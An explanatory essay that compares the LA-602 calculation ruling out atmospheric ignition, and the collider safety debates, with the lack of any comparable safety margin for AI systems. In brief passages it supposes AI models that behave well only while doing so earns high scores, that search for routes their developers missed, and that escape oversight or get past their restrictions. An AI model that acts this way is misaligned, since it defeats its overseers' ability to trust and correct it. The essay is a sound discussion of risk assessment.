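# Can AI catastrophe be ruled out without a theory that gives a safety margin?

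## The calculation that ruled out igniting the atmosphere, and what AI lacks

An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity that AI systems cause or help people to cause. The cases researchers discuss most are an engineered pandemic, the destruction of critical infrastructure, and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Developers and regulators need grounds for believing that a particular system will not cause a catastrophe. Today those grounds come mostly from testing, in which developers give a system sample tasks, watch what it does, and infer how it will behave in wide use. Testing can reveal a danger, but it is much weaker as proof that there is none, because testers can sample only the situations they think of, and a single situation they missed may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

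Engineers in older fields can often do better, because they have a theory from which to calculate how far a design is from failure. During the Second World War, physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, asked whether a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere and end life on Earth. They concluded that it could not, and could say by what factor it fell short. Their calculation gives a standard for judging the arguments that people now make for the safety of AI. Writers on AI risk often describe the episode as scientists gambling with the world, but the physics supports a different reading.

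### Teller's worry

In 1942 a small group of theorists met in Berkeley, California, with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory. One of them, Hans Bethe, recalled the discussions in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The group had an idea for a second kind of bomb, in which a fission explosion, which splits heavy nuclei, would heat deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, until its light nuclei fused. One day Edward Teller asked about the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can rearrange into other nuclei and release a great deal of energy. If a bomb could start that reaction in one pocket of air, the heat might start it in the next.

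Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory and was an authority on how hot matter loses energy as radiation. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) places their conversation at Compton's holiday house in Michigan in the summer of 1942, and notes that Compton later recalled agreeing that more experiments were needed. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He told Horgan that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this, and that no doubt remained by July 1945, when the project set off the first nuclear explosion in the Trinity test.

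Teller later assigned Emil Konopinski to do a fuller calculation. The best-known version is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946 and kept secret until the 1970s. It presents a mature form of the argument, but it came a year after Trinity, so nobody could have relied on it at the test. Wartime estimates had used the same reasoning. In one of them, energy losses were 60 times the gains for air at a temperature of 3 million electronvolts, about a hundred times the temperature at which the physicists expected deuterium to ignite.

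### The calculation step by step

A fire spreads when each newly heated region releases more energy than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same test to nuclear burning. For each temperature, they calculated how fast fusion would release energy in air and how fast the hot air would lose it. If losses exceeded gains at every temperature, no bomb could be hot enough to ignite the air. Where they didn't know enough about a process, they chose the value that made the danger look larger. A premise deliberately set this way is called a *conservative assumption*.

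They first considered which elements in the air could act as fuel. Oxygen, carbon and the rare gases have more stable nuclei than nitrogen and would yield comparatively little energy, so the main concern was collisions between two nitrogen-14 nuclei. The two nuclei can merge completely into silicon and emit a gamma ray, but this happens rarely, and the gamma ray carries its energy out of the burning region. Of the remaining outcomes, the one that releases the most energy produces a magnesium-24 nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), along with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The authors assumed 17.7 MeV for every reaction, although other outcomes, such as carbon plus oxygen, release less.

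They then needed the reaction's cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Physicists measure it in barns, and one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen on nitrogen, so they used the geometric size of the nuclei, which gives about 2 barns, and assumed that every hit produced a reaction. They did the calculation in two versions. One kept the cross section at 2 barns at all energies. The other used a formula by the physicist George Gamow to reduce it at low energies, because two positively charged nuclei repel each other and slow ones seldom get through the barrier. The two versions converge at high temperatures.

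The energy gain per nitrogen nucleus is then

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹; ⟨σv⟩ is the cross section times the relative speed of the nuclei, averaged over all the speeds present at a given temperature; and Q is 17.7 MeV. The factor of one half enters because each reaction uses up two nuclei. With a constant 2 barns the gain comes to about 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature, also in MeV. (Physicists give very high temperatures as energies per particle; 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees.) At 10 MeV each nitrogen nucleus would on average release about 1.3 MeV every microsecond.

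"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers other reactions that could add to this. A bomb near the sea might throw up clouds of steam, which contains hydrogen, whose nuclei are single protons. However, the cross section for a proton striking nitrogen is only about 1 barn, and one of the two proton reactions with enough energy to matter needs nitrogen-15, a rare isotope. The debris of the first reactions could also strike fresh nitrogen. Some measurements were available for neutrons and alpha particles, and even the peak cross sections were only about an eighth of a barn.

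The burning air loses energy mainly by emitting X-rays. Air this hot has electrons that have come loose from their atoms. The nuclei share their energy quickly among themselves and more slowly with the electrons. Whenever an electron swerves past a nucleus, it emits X-rays, a process called *bremsstrahlung* (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the burning region. The calculation finds the rate of this loss by solving for the electron temperature at which electrons gain energy from the nuclei as fast as they radiate it away.

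They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. It is in the thousands at lower temperatures but shrinks as the air gets hotter, which they called "disquieting". Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes a passage from their abstract that puts the factor at its lowest, "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature". Even there, and with the exaggerated figures for the reaction, air would lose energy about 1.6 times as fast as it gained it.

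A factor of 1.6 is small, and the report also considers whether a bomb could bring air into that range at all. The alpha particles from the reaction carry most of its useful energy, and the report estimates that they would travel about 57 metres through the hot air before giving it up. In a smaller fireball they would escape into cold air and take the heat with them. A bomb would therefore have to heat a sphere of about 57 metres radius, which contains some 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating the nuclei alone to 10 MeV takes about 6 × 10³² MeV. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium yields about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the bomb would need more than a million kilograms even if no energy were lost. The report estimates that at most about 1% of the energy would heat the air in the required way, which raises the requirement to over a hundred million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned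 in the 20-kiloton Trinity bomb.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered deuterium bombs as well as fission bombs, and expected them to be more dangerous because less of their energy would go into radiation. They also considered nitrogen reactions that leave only carbon and oxygen. These fragments are heavier and more highly charged, so they stop sooner, and a sphere of about 7 metres would suffice. But those reactions release less energy, which widens the gap between energy loss and gain.

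A fireball's size also works against a spreading reaction. In a large fireball, X-rays collide with hot electrons on their way out and, on average, gain energy from them, a form of Compton scattering. The electrons therefore lose energy faster, and this effect grows with the size of the fireball. By the calculation's estimate, it would quench a spreading reaction within a few hundred metres. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the calculation's summary as saying that, even for bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, Compton scattering "will make a chain reaction in air impossible".

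### The authors' doubts, and later checks

The closing paragraphs of LA-602, to which Kent (2002) draws attention in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, are more guarded than its abstract. LA-602 allows for a distant chance that burning might spread through the atmosphere in some less simple way than the one it modelled. It also calls further work highly desirable because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. The 2-barn figure, on which the whole estimate of energy gain depended, was inferred from the size of a nucleus. LA-602 adds that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination.

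Further work followed in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between medium-heavy nuclei. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Alexander Zucker and others found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told Zucker directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke also identify a reaction that the 1946 analysis left out, in which neutrons from the bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. The reaction releases too little energy to sustain a fire, but bomb tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the air by the 1960s. The omission did not change the conclusion, but it shows that three able physicists could overlook a process in a gas as simple as air.

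Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood returned to the question in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979). They derived the conditions that any self-spreading nuclear detonation must meet and found that neither the air nor the oceans can meet them "under any circumstances". They also calculated that oceans with about twenty times their actual share of deuterium would burn if someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in them, about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet test of 1961.

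### The "three in a million" figure

Popular accounts often give a probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but the number is doubtful. It comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and "Calculation proved the figures slightly less".

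No known calculation could have produced Compton's figure for the probability of catastrophe. LA-602 compares rates of energy loss and gain. As Kent points out, it contains no estimate of that probability, nor any result from which someone could derive one. Turning a ratio of 1.6 into odds would require judging how likely it is that the physics or the arithmetic is wrong, and LA-602 includes no such judgment. Bethe rejected the figure repeatedly. In a 1976 letter quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and in 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that he thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

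It is also uncertain how much of the interview is genuine. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat passages from Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But Kent observes that Compton apparently never corrected the article, though he had every reason to if it made him look reckless, and infers that he probably did say what it reported. Both points can be true. Compton may have named three in a million as the highest risk he would accept, without anyone having computed the actual risk to compare with it. Later accounts give different figures. An addendum to Horgan's interview gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and Teller, in a filmed recollection for Web of Stories, spoke of "one in a million" before saying that the true chance was zero. Compton's figure has also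 entered discussions of AI, where some researchers have proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant" for their own systems.

### What made it a bound

A *bounding argument* is an argument that a risk or other quantity cannot exceed a stated value, without predicting its exact value. Kent distinguishes bounds from estimates when discussing later arguments about particle colliders. A bound is compatible with any risk below it, including zero, whereas an estimate gives a value for the risk itself. LA-602 is a bounding argument about energy. The actual rate of nitrogen fusion at 10 MeV was unknown, but the argument did not need it. It relied on four ingredients.

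One was a *governing theory*, a tested set of laws from which someone can calculate a system's behaviour in conditions that nobody has tried. Bethe (1946), writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explained why he trusted the theory here. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, and at that temperature nuclei collide with less energy than physicists routinely gave them in the laboratory. Extrapolating to lower energies required only standard quantum mechanics, which experiments on light nuclei had confirmed. He worried most about a resonance, an energy at which a reaction becomes far more likely, so he assumed the strongest resonance possible. The result was still many powers of ten too low for a chain reaction.

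Bethe's second argument came from the stars. The centre of an ordinary star is about twenty times hotter than the air around a bomb, but its carbon would take millions of years to burn, which is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. Stars keep burning only because their radiation cannot easily escape. Bethe considered this argument weaker than the first because astronomers' knowledge of temperatures inside stars was itself partly theoretical.

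LA-602 also worked through a closed list of possible reactions and dismissed each in turn. The list could be closed because air has few constituents, and the conservation of energy and charge limits what any two nuclei can turn into. Such a list still depends on the judgment of the people who draw it up. In 1954, the Castle Bravo test far exceeded its predicted yield because of a reaction that the American bomb designers had discounted.

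Because they deliberately exaggerated the danger, they could tolerate some ignorance. The true cross section could differ from 2 barns, but they had reason to expect it to differ in the safe direction, and it did. Finally, they had a *safety margin*, which is the distance, as a ratio or a difference, between the worst expected condition and the point where catastrophe becomes possible. Loss and gain are both measured in MeV per microsecond, and ignition begins where the ratio of loss to gain falls to 1. A reader could see that a ratio of 1.6 was uncomfortable, that 60 was better, and what sort of measurement would change the ratio.

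The alternative is *empirical evaluation*, which means testing a system on sample tasks or situations and inferring its risk from the results. A nuclear test that doesn't ignite the atmosphere is evidence of this kind. It is good evidence about bombs of that size, but getting it requires taking the risk first, and without a theory it is little help in judging a bomb a thousand times larger.

### Why training an AI system yields no such calculation

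The difference begins with how AI systems are made. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, is a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose the arrangement of the operations, the data and the training procedure, but a program sets the parameters. It starts from random values, has the network predict the next word or word fragment in a text, measures how far off the prediction was, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Further training rewards the model for answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly, or for finishing tasks.

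The mechanisms that let a model write a working program or plan an experiment develop through the adjustments made during training. Nobody designs them the way engineers design a bomb, so no drawing shows where they are or what their limits are. Researchers can identify some of the parts inside a trained model, but they cannot yet use those parts to determine the most that the whole model could do.

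One thing about training is predictable. The average prediction error, called the *training loss*, falls smoothly as models grow, and developers describe the fall with scaling laws such as

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. The fitted curve can forecast the loss of a very large model before anyone trains it. This looks like the start of a governing theory, and it may be one for the loss itself.

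The loss, however, is an average over all the text, and a dangerous skill may barely affect it. Suppose a skill affects one word fragment in ten million, and a model that masters it cuts its error on those fragments from 5 units to 1. The average loss then drops by 0.0000004, which is far too little for any forecast to detect. Two models with nearly the same loss could therefore differ in whether they have the dangerous skill. Developers can also fit trends to scores on particular tests, with some success, but these trends only summarize past models and give no reason why the next model must follow them.

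A model's goals are even harder to predict. Training rewards what a model does on the training tasks, so a model that has acquired the aims its developers intended can receive the same rewards throughout training as one that behaves well because doing so earns high scores. The two may act differently when behaving well no longer earns high scores. No equation predicts from the data and the training procedure which kind of model developers will get.

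### What stands in for the four ingredients

Instead of established laws, AI developers have curves fitted to the loss and to some test scores. They also extrapolate in the less favourable direction, because each new generation of AI models is typically larger or more heavily trained than the ones used to fit the curves. Bethe, by contrast, was confident because he was reasoning towards lower energies, and he warned in the same article that at higher energies "new phenomena will certainly come in".

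For AI, specialists have threat models instead of a closed list of reactions. These are written accounts of how a system might contribute to a biological attack, break into computer networks or escape oversight. They are useful, but no conservation law guarantees that the list is complete. The possible routes to catastrophe involve software, institutions and people, and they change when people connect a model to new tools. Unlike nitrogen in the atmosphere, a capable system also searches for ways to reach its objective, including ways its developers did not consider.

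AI safety evaluators can make conservative assumptions. They may test a model with its safeguards off, or assume that attackers have stolen it and can spend heavily on getting the best performance from it. But it is hard to know when an assumption is pessimistic enough. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could use the size of a nucleus as an upper limit on its cross section. The corresponding limit for an AI system would be that it can do anything physically possible, and assuming that gives no reassurance. Any milder assumption is a judgement about how capable the system could be, which is what is in dispute.

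Tests of AI models don't provide a safety margin. Their results have units, such as the percentage of problems solved or the length of the tasks a model can finish, and developers can set thresholds in those units and promise to act when a model crosses them. But they choose the thresholds by expert judgement. An evaluator who learns that a model solves 80% of a set of problems in laboratory virology has no way to calculate whether catastrophe already became possible at 60%, will become possible at 95%, or requires a level of ability beyond what the test can measure. Nobody can therefore calculate how far that model is from being able to cause a catastrophe, as three physicists calculated how far the atmosphere was from igniting. The absence of a margin is no evidence that the risk is high, and the true risk from a given model may well be nil.

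## How much a bound is worth when its argument may be wrong

Bethe called the ignition of the atmosphere impossible, but he was justified in saying so only if the physics was right, he and his colleagues had applied it correctly to air, and nobody had made an arithmetic mistake. Every bounding argument depends on similar conditions. *Argument error* is the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind a bound is wrong. It makes little difference to everyday risks. But when the estimated probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, the chance that the argument behind the estimate is wrong may be far larger than that.

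### Adding the chance of error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the arithmetic. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can only give P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), which is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

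Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the reader's estimate, and the possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Refining the reported figure would barely change this total, which would still be about one in a million if the report had found a probability of zero.

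Doubt about an argument could raise or lower a reported risk of 30%, but it could lower a reported risk of one in a billion by almost nothing. Correcting for this doubt also matters only when the reported risk is tiny. Adding 0.001 percentage points makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%, but it doubles a risk of 0.001%.

The estimate that one argument in a thousand is flawed has some basis. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. According to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is weak evidence about physics, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, because papers in the hard sciences may contain fewer errors. But retraction counts also leave out flaws that nobody has noticed.

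P(X|not A) is even harder to estimate and easy to forget. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, LA-602 overlooked the production of carbon-14, but the atmosphere was in no danger of igniting.

### Theory, model and calculation

To make P(A) easier to judge, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The theory is the general body of laws, such as Newtonian mechanics. The model applies those laws to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation works out the model's consequences. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

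P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but it is adequate for predicting the paths of most asteroids. Even if each of the argument's three parts has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of failing.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is their example of a failed theory. Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Physicists did not yet know about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, and Kelvin's model was also flawed. The engineer John Perry pointed out in 1895 that heat might move through the Earth's interior much faster than the model assumed, which could by itself stretch the age to billions of years. Conservative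 assumptions give little protection against an error like Kelvin's, because people can only exaggerate the effects they know about.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 was a failure of the model. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts in a mature science and knew that a mistake could kill people.

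Calculations can also fail because of simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. From this, Ord and colleagues infer that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. Reviews can miss even basic errors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider burst during a test in 2007, after its builders and four engineering reviews had missed a simple balance of forces.

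### Experiments that nature has already run

The debate over the safety of particle colliders is the best-documented case of argument error, because physicists published their bounds and other physicists criticized them. It began in 1999 over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. It resumed over the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

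Critics raised three ways a collision might cause disaster. It might tip the vacuum of space into a lower energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks, which could absorb ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Or it might make a microscopic black hole that grew.

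The standard reply is the *cosmic-ray argument*. Fast particles from space have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Some carry more than 10²⁰ electronvolts, enough for collisions above 100 trillion electronvolts (TeV), while the LHC's design energy is 14 TeV. If such collisions could destroy planets or stars, astronomers should see the damage. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used the argument in 1983, in response to the fear of vacuum decay. It is difficult to show that the natural collisions are equivalent to those in a collider, although the argument appears to need no theory because the natural collisions have already happened.

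Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found that cosmic-ray and collider collisions differ in how fast their products move. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, it strikes a nucleus at rest, so whatever the collision makes flies off at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up in its next collision. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and might leave a strangelet almost at rest, so it could survive. The Moon's long existence might therefore be no evidence that RHIC is safe.

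They found natural head-on collisions in space, where cosmic rays occasionally hit each other. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars, which they would convert to strange matter in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and would have noticed many extra ones. By this reasoning, the chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet is below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

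Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent objected that they had misread their own result. At a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63%.

The argument also needs about 30 steps, by Ord and colleagues' count. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. An error does not mean a catastrophe will happen, but for the error term to stay below 2 × 10⁻⁹, the chance of catastrophe given an error would have to be less than about one in 1.5 million. Dar and colleagues gave no argument for that.

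Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, identified assumptions that might fail in the argument by Dar and colleagues. They assumed that strangelets survive if they move at less than a tenth of the speed of light. The strength of the bound depends on the cube of that speed, so if the true limit were a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound would be a thousand times weaker. They also assumed that strangelets last long enough to be swept into a star. A strangelet with a lifetime anywhere between a millionth of a second and a million years might destroy the Earth from inside a laboratory, yet almost never survive in space long enough to damage a star. Kent was playing devil's advocate and did not think the risk was large. He argued more generally that observations alone never yield a bound, because some theory must connect the observed case to the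 new one, and that a bound of one in a billion requires equally strong confidence in that theory.

### The survivors' view

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), published five years after RHIC began running, explained a further weakness in using the Earth's survival as evidence. Nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed long ago. Even if some cosmic process sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would live in one of the rare regions it had missed. They would therefore find an unbroken record of survival whether the danger was common or rare.

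Part of the solution is to use evidence that people could have seen whether or not a catastrophe had happened. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and if one had, there would probably still be astronomers to notice. This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, which would arrive at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. For that case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes struck at a constant rate 1/τ, a region would remain intact for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If they were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, which implies with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They took natural collisions to be at least a thousand times as frequent as artificial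 ones, which gave a collider risk of less than 10⁻¹² a year.

Within weeks, Kent argued in a short reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that the correction contained a fundamental error. If catastrophes can only destroy planets that already exist, then planets that form early and late are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, and when the Earth formed gives no information about the danger. The exponential factor belongs in the formula only if the process also prevents planets from forming later. That is reasonable for vacuum decay, which would permanently ruin a region, but not for strangelets, black holes or asteroids. Kent added that on sufficiently conservative assumptions the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten. The correction, which addressed a flaw the original safety case had missed, therefore had at least one weak step itself.

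### Independent layers and shared premises

No argument is certain, so some doubt always remains, but a second argument can reduce it if it would fail for different reasons. Suppose two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong one time in a million. But if half of each argument's chance of error comes from a shared premise, both are wrong whenever that premise is false, which is one time in two thousand, so the second argument only halves the doubt.

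Kelvin, for example, estimated the Sun's age as well as the Earth's. He assumed that the Sun shone by slowly contracting, and got a similarly short time. The two results seemed to confirm each other, but both depended on the assumption that no unknown source of energy existed.

The argument that the LHC would not create dangerous black holes changed several times before it had independent layers of support. According to Johnson, physicists said in 1999 that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theorists had predicted but nobody had observed. The next year a prominent physicist questioned that theory, and CERN commissioned new work.

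The result was a long analysis by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They first argue that the black holes would evaporate. Quantum mechanics lets any object decay unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such law protects these black holes, so they should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Giddings and Mangano then suppose this argument is wrong. Most of the black holes would start out with an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Both have survived, so a dangerous black hole would have to be stable and also lose its charge.

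These two layers are not independent. Black holes should lose their charge through a quantum process closely related to the one that makes them evaporate. This usually helps the case for safety, because if both processes work, the black hole evaporates, and if neither does, it keeps its charge. But Giddings and Mangano point out that charge is lost just outside the horizon, while evaporation involves the horizon itself. A single mistake in the theory of horizons could mean that black holes lose their charge but don't evaporate, in which case both layers would fail.

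For that reason most of the paper concerns black holes that are stable and neutral. How fast they would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity unusually strong. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would make black holes that destroy white dwarfs, the dense remnants of ordinary stars, long before they reached the billion-year ages astronomers observe. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at any distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star, so that any error in either assumption would overstate the danger.

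This third layer relies on how gravity and matter behave at distances where physicists have tested them well, and needs no theory of horizons. However, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, notes that strong magnetic fields around dense stars slow incoming cosmic rays. This weakened the evidence from neutron stars and left only eight observed white dwarfs with suitable properties.

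Johnson reports that Mangano once put the chance of such a white dwarf surviving, if dangerous black holes were possible, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson replies that between one in ten and one in a hundred scientific papers contain serious errors, and that this error rate mostly determines the upper bound on the risk. His reply leaves out P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. Even if the white-dwarf argument failed, a catastrophe would still require extra dimensions of a particular kind, and black holes that neither evaporate nor keep their charge. But he is right that nobody should take 10⁻⁴⁰ as the risk of running the machine.

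### Who writes the argument

The people who make the arguments can also be a shared source of error, even though they appear in none of the premises. The five people who wrote CERN's safety report all worked in the lab's theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called the conclusion of such reviews "foregone".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a similar complaint in a June 2008 essay that members of the forum LessWrong discussed again in *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*. He contrasted LA-602 with *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety study by four physicists for Brookhaven. LA-602, a secret report for specialists, worked through the calculation before reaching a conclusion and admitted its gaps. The Brookhaven study opened with six pages of conclusions for the public and put the mathematics in appendices. Yudkowsky did not think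 RHIC was dangerous, but he thought its reviewers had known the answer before they began, so their review was worth little more than their first impressions.

Kent's account of the first draft supports Yudkowsky. The reviewers had written that one bound, a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the Earth, left "a comfortable margin of error", and they withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them. Yudkowsky's proposal to keep such analyses secret so that scientists can be frank is less convincing. Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom could find the flaws in the RHIC arguments because the arguments were public. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team argue for safety, another attack that argument, and outsiders repeat the calculations.

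### How small is small enough?

Kent suggests judging whether a bound is reassuring by asking if people would accept a risk as large as the bound allows. Dar and colleagues' bound for RHIC was 2 × 10⁻⁸ over its planned ten years. With six billion people then alive, that allows 120 expected deaths, and no government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill that many people.

Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, under which the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people should stay below one in a million. Scaled up to the death of everyone on Earth, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If future generations count equally, it falls to about 10⁻²². Some people prefer to compare a new risk with natural ones, such as the roughly one in a billion yearly chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity. Kent replies that a natural danger does not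 entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. He partly accepts a fairer criticism, that his figures ignore the benefits of an experiment.

These standards look unattainable under the formula. If a safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of catastrophe given an error must be below 10⁻¹¹ to meet the 10⁻¹⁵ standard. Ord and colleagues used a much looser limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the LHC. Even then, the chance of catastrophe given an error had to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified that figure.

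One objection to this reasoning is that it forbids everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, since any proof might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel. With a collider, critics have described a mechanism that operates only if the machine runs. The reply works for pencils, but it leaves open how plausible a mechanism must be before the risks no longer cancel. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it, and he addresses the same objection. He grants that in practice people must rely on experts to decide which remote dangers deserve attention. He adds that the problem hardly arises for AI, because the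 probabilities of disaster that AI researchers propose are "very far from tiny".

### What to ask of any bound

A reader can start assessing a bound by identifying the premises it depends on. The strangelet argument assumes that strangelets live long enough to reach a star. If that is false, the bound fails, however conservative the other values in the calculation are. The next step is to ask how likely the premise is to be false, and whether any other argument would still hold if it were. In the case of black holes, the survival of white dwarfs is useful because it would still be evidence of safety if the theory that black holes evaporate were wrong.

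A flaw in the safety argument for a collider is not very worrying, because it does not make strangelets or stable black holes more likely to exist. A flaw is more worrying for an AI system that can already do a great deal of harm and whose developers rely on a single argument that it cannot get past its restrictions. If that argument is wrong, the probability of catastrophe, P(X|not A), depends on what the system would then do, and the developers have no theory from which to calculate that.

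## How low a risk testing alone can show

Developers who have no theory of their system can still run it many times, count the failures, and calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. Testing can therefore supply a bounding argument, which requires premises about how the tests relate to later use but no account of what happens inside the system. However, halving the limit takes twice as many tests, and for catastrophic risks the number needed soon becomes too large to run.

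### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chance of failure in another. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large p could be before their clean record becomes implausible. If they count anything below a 5% chance as implausible, the limit is the value of p for which

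(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need 4.6 million. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million trials in total for 95% confidence.

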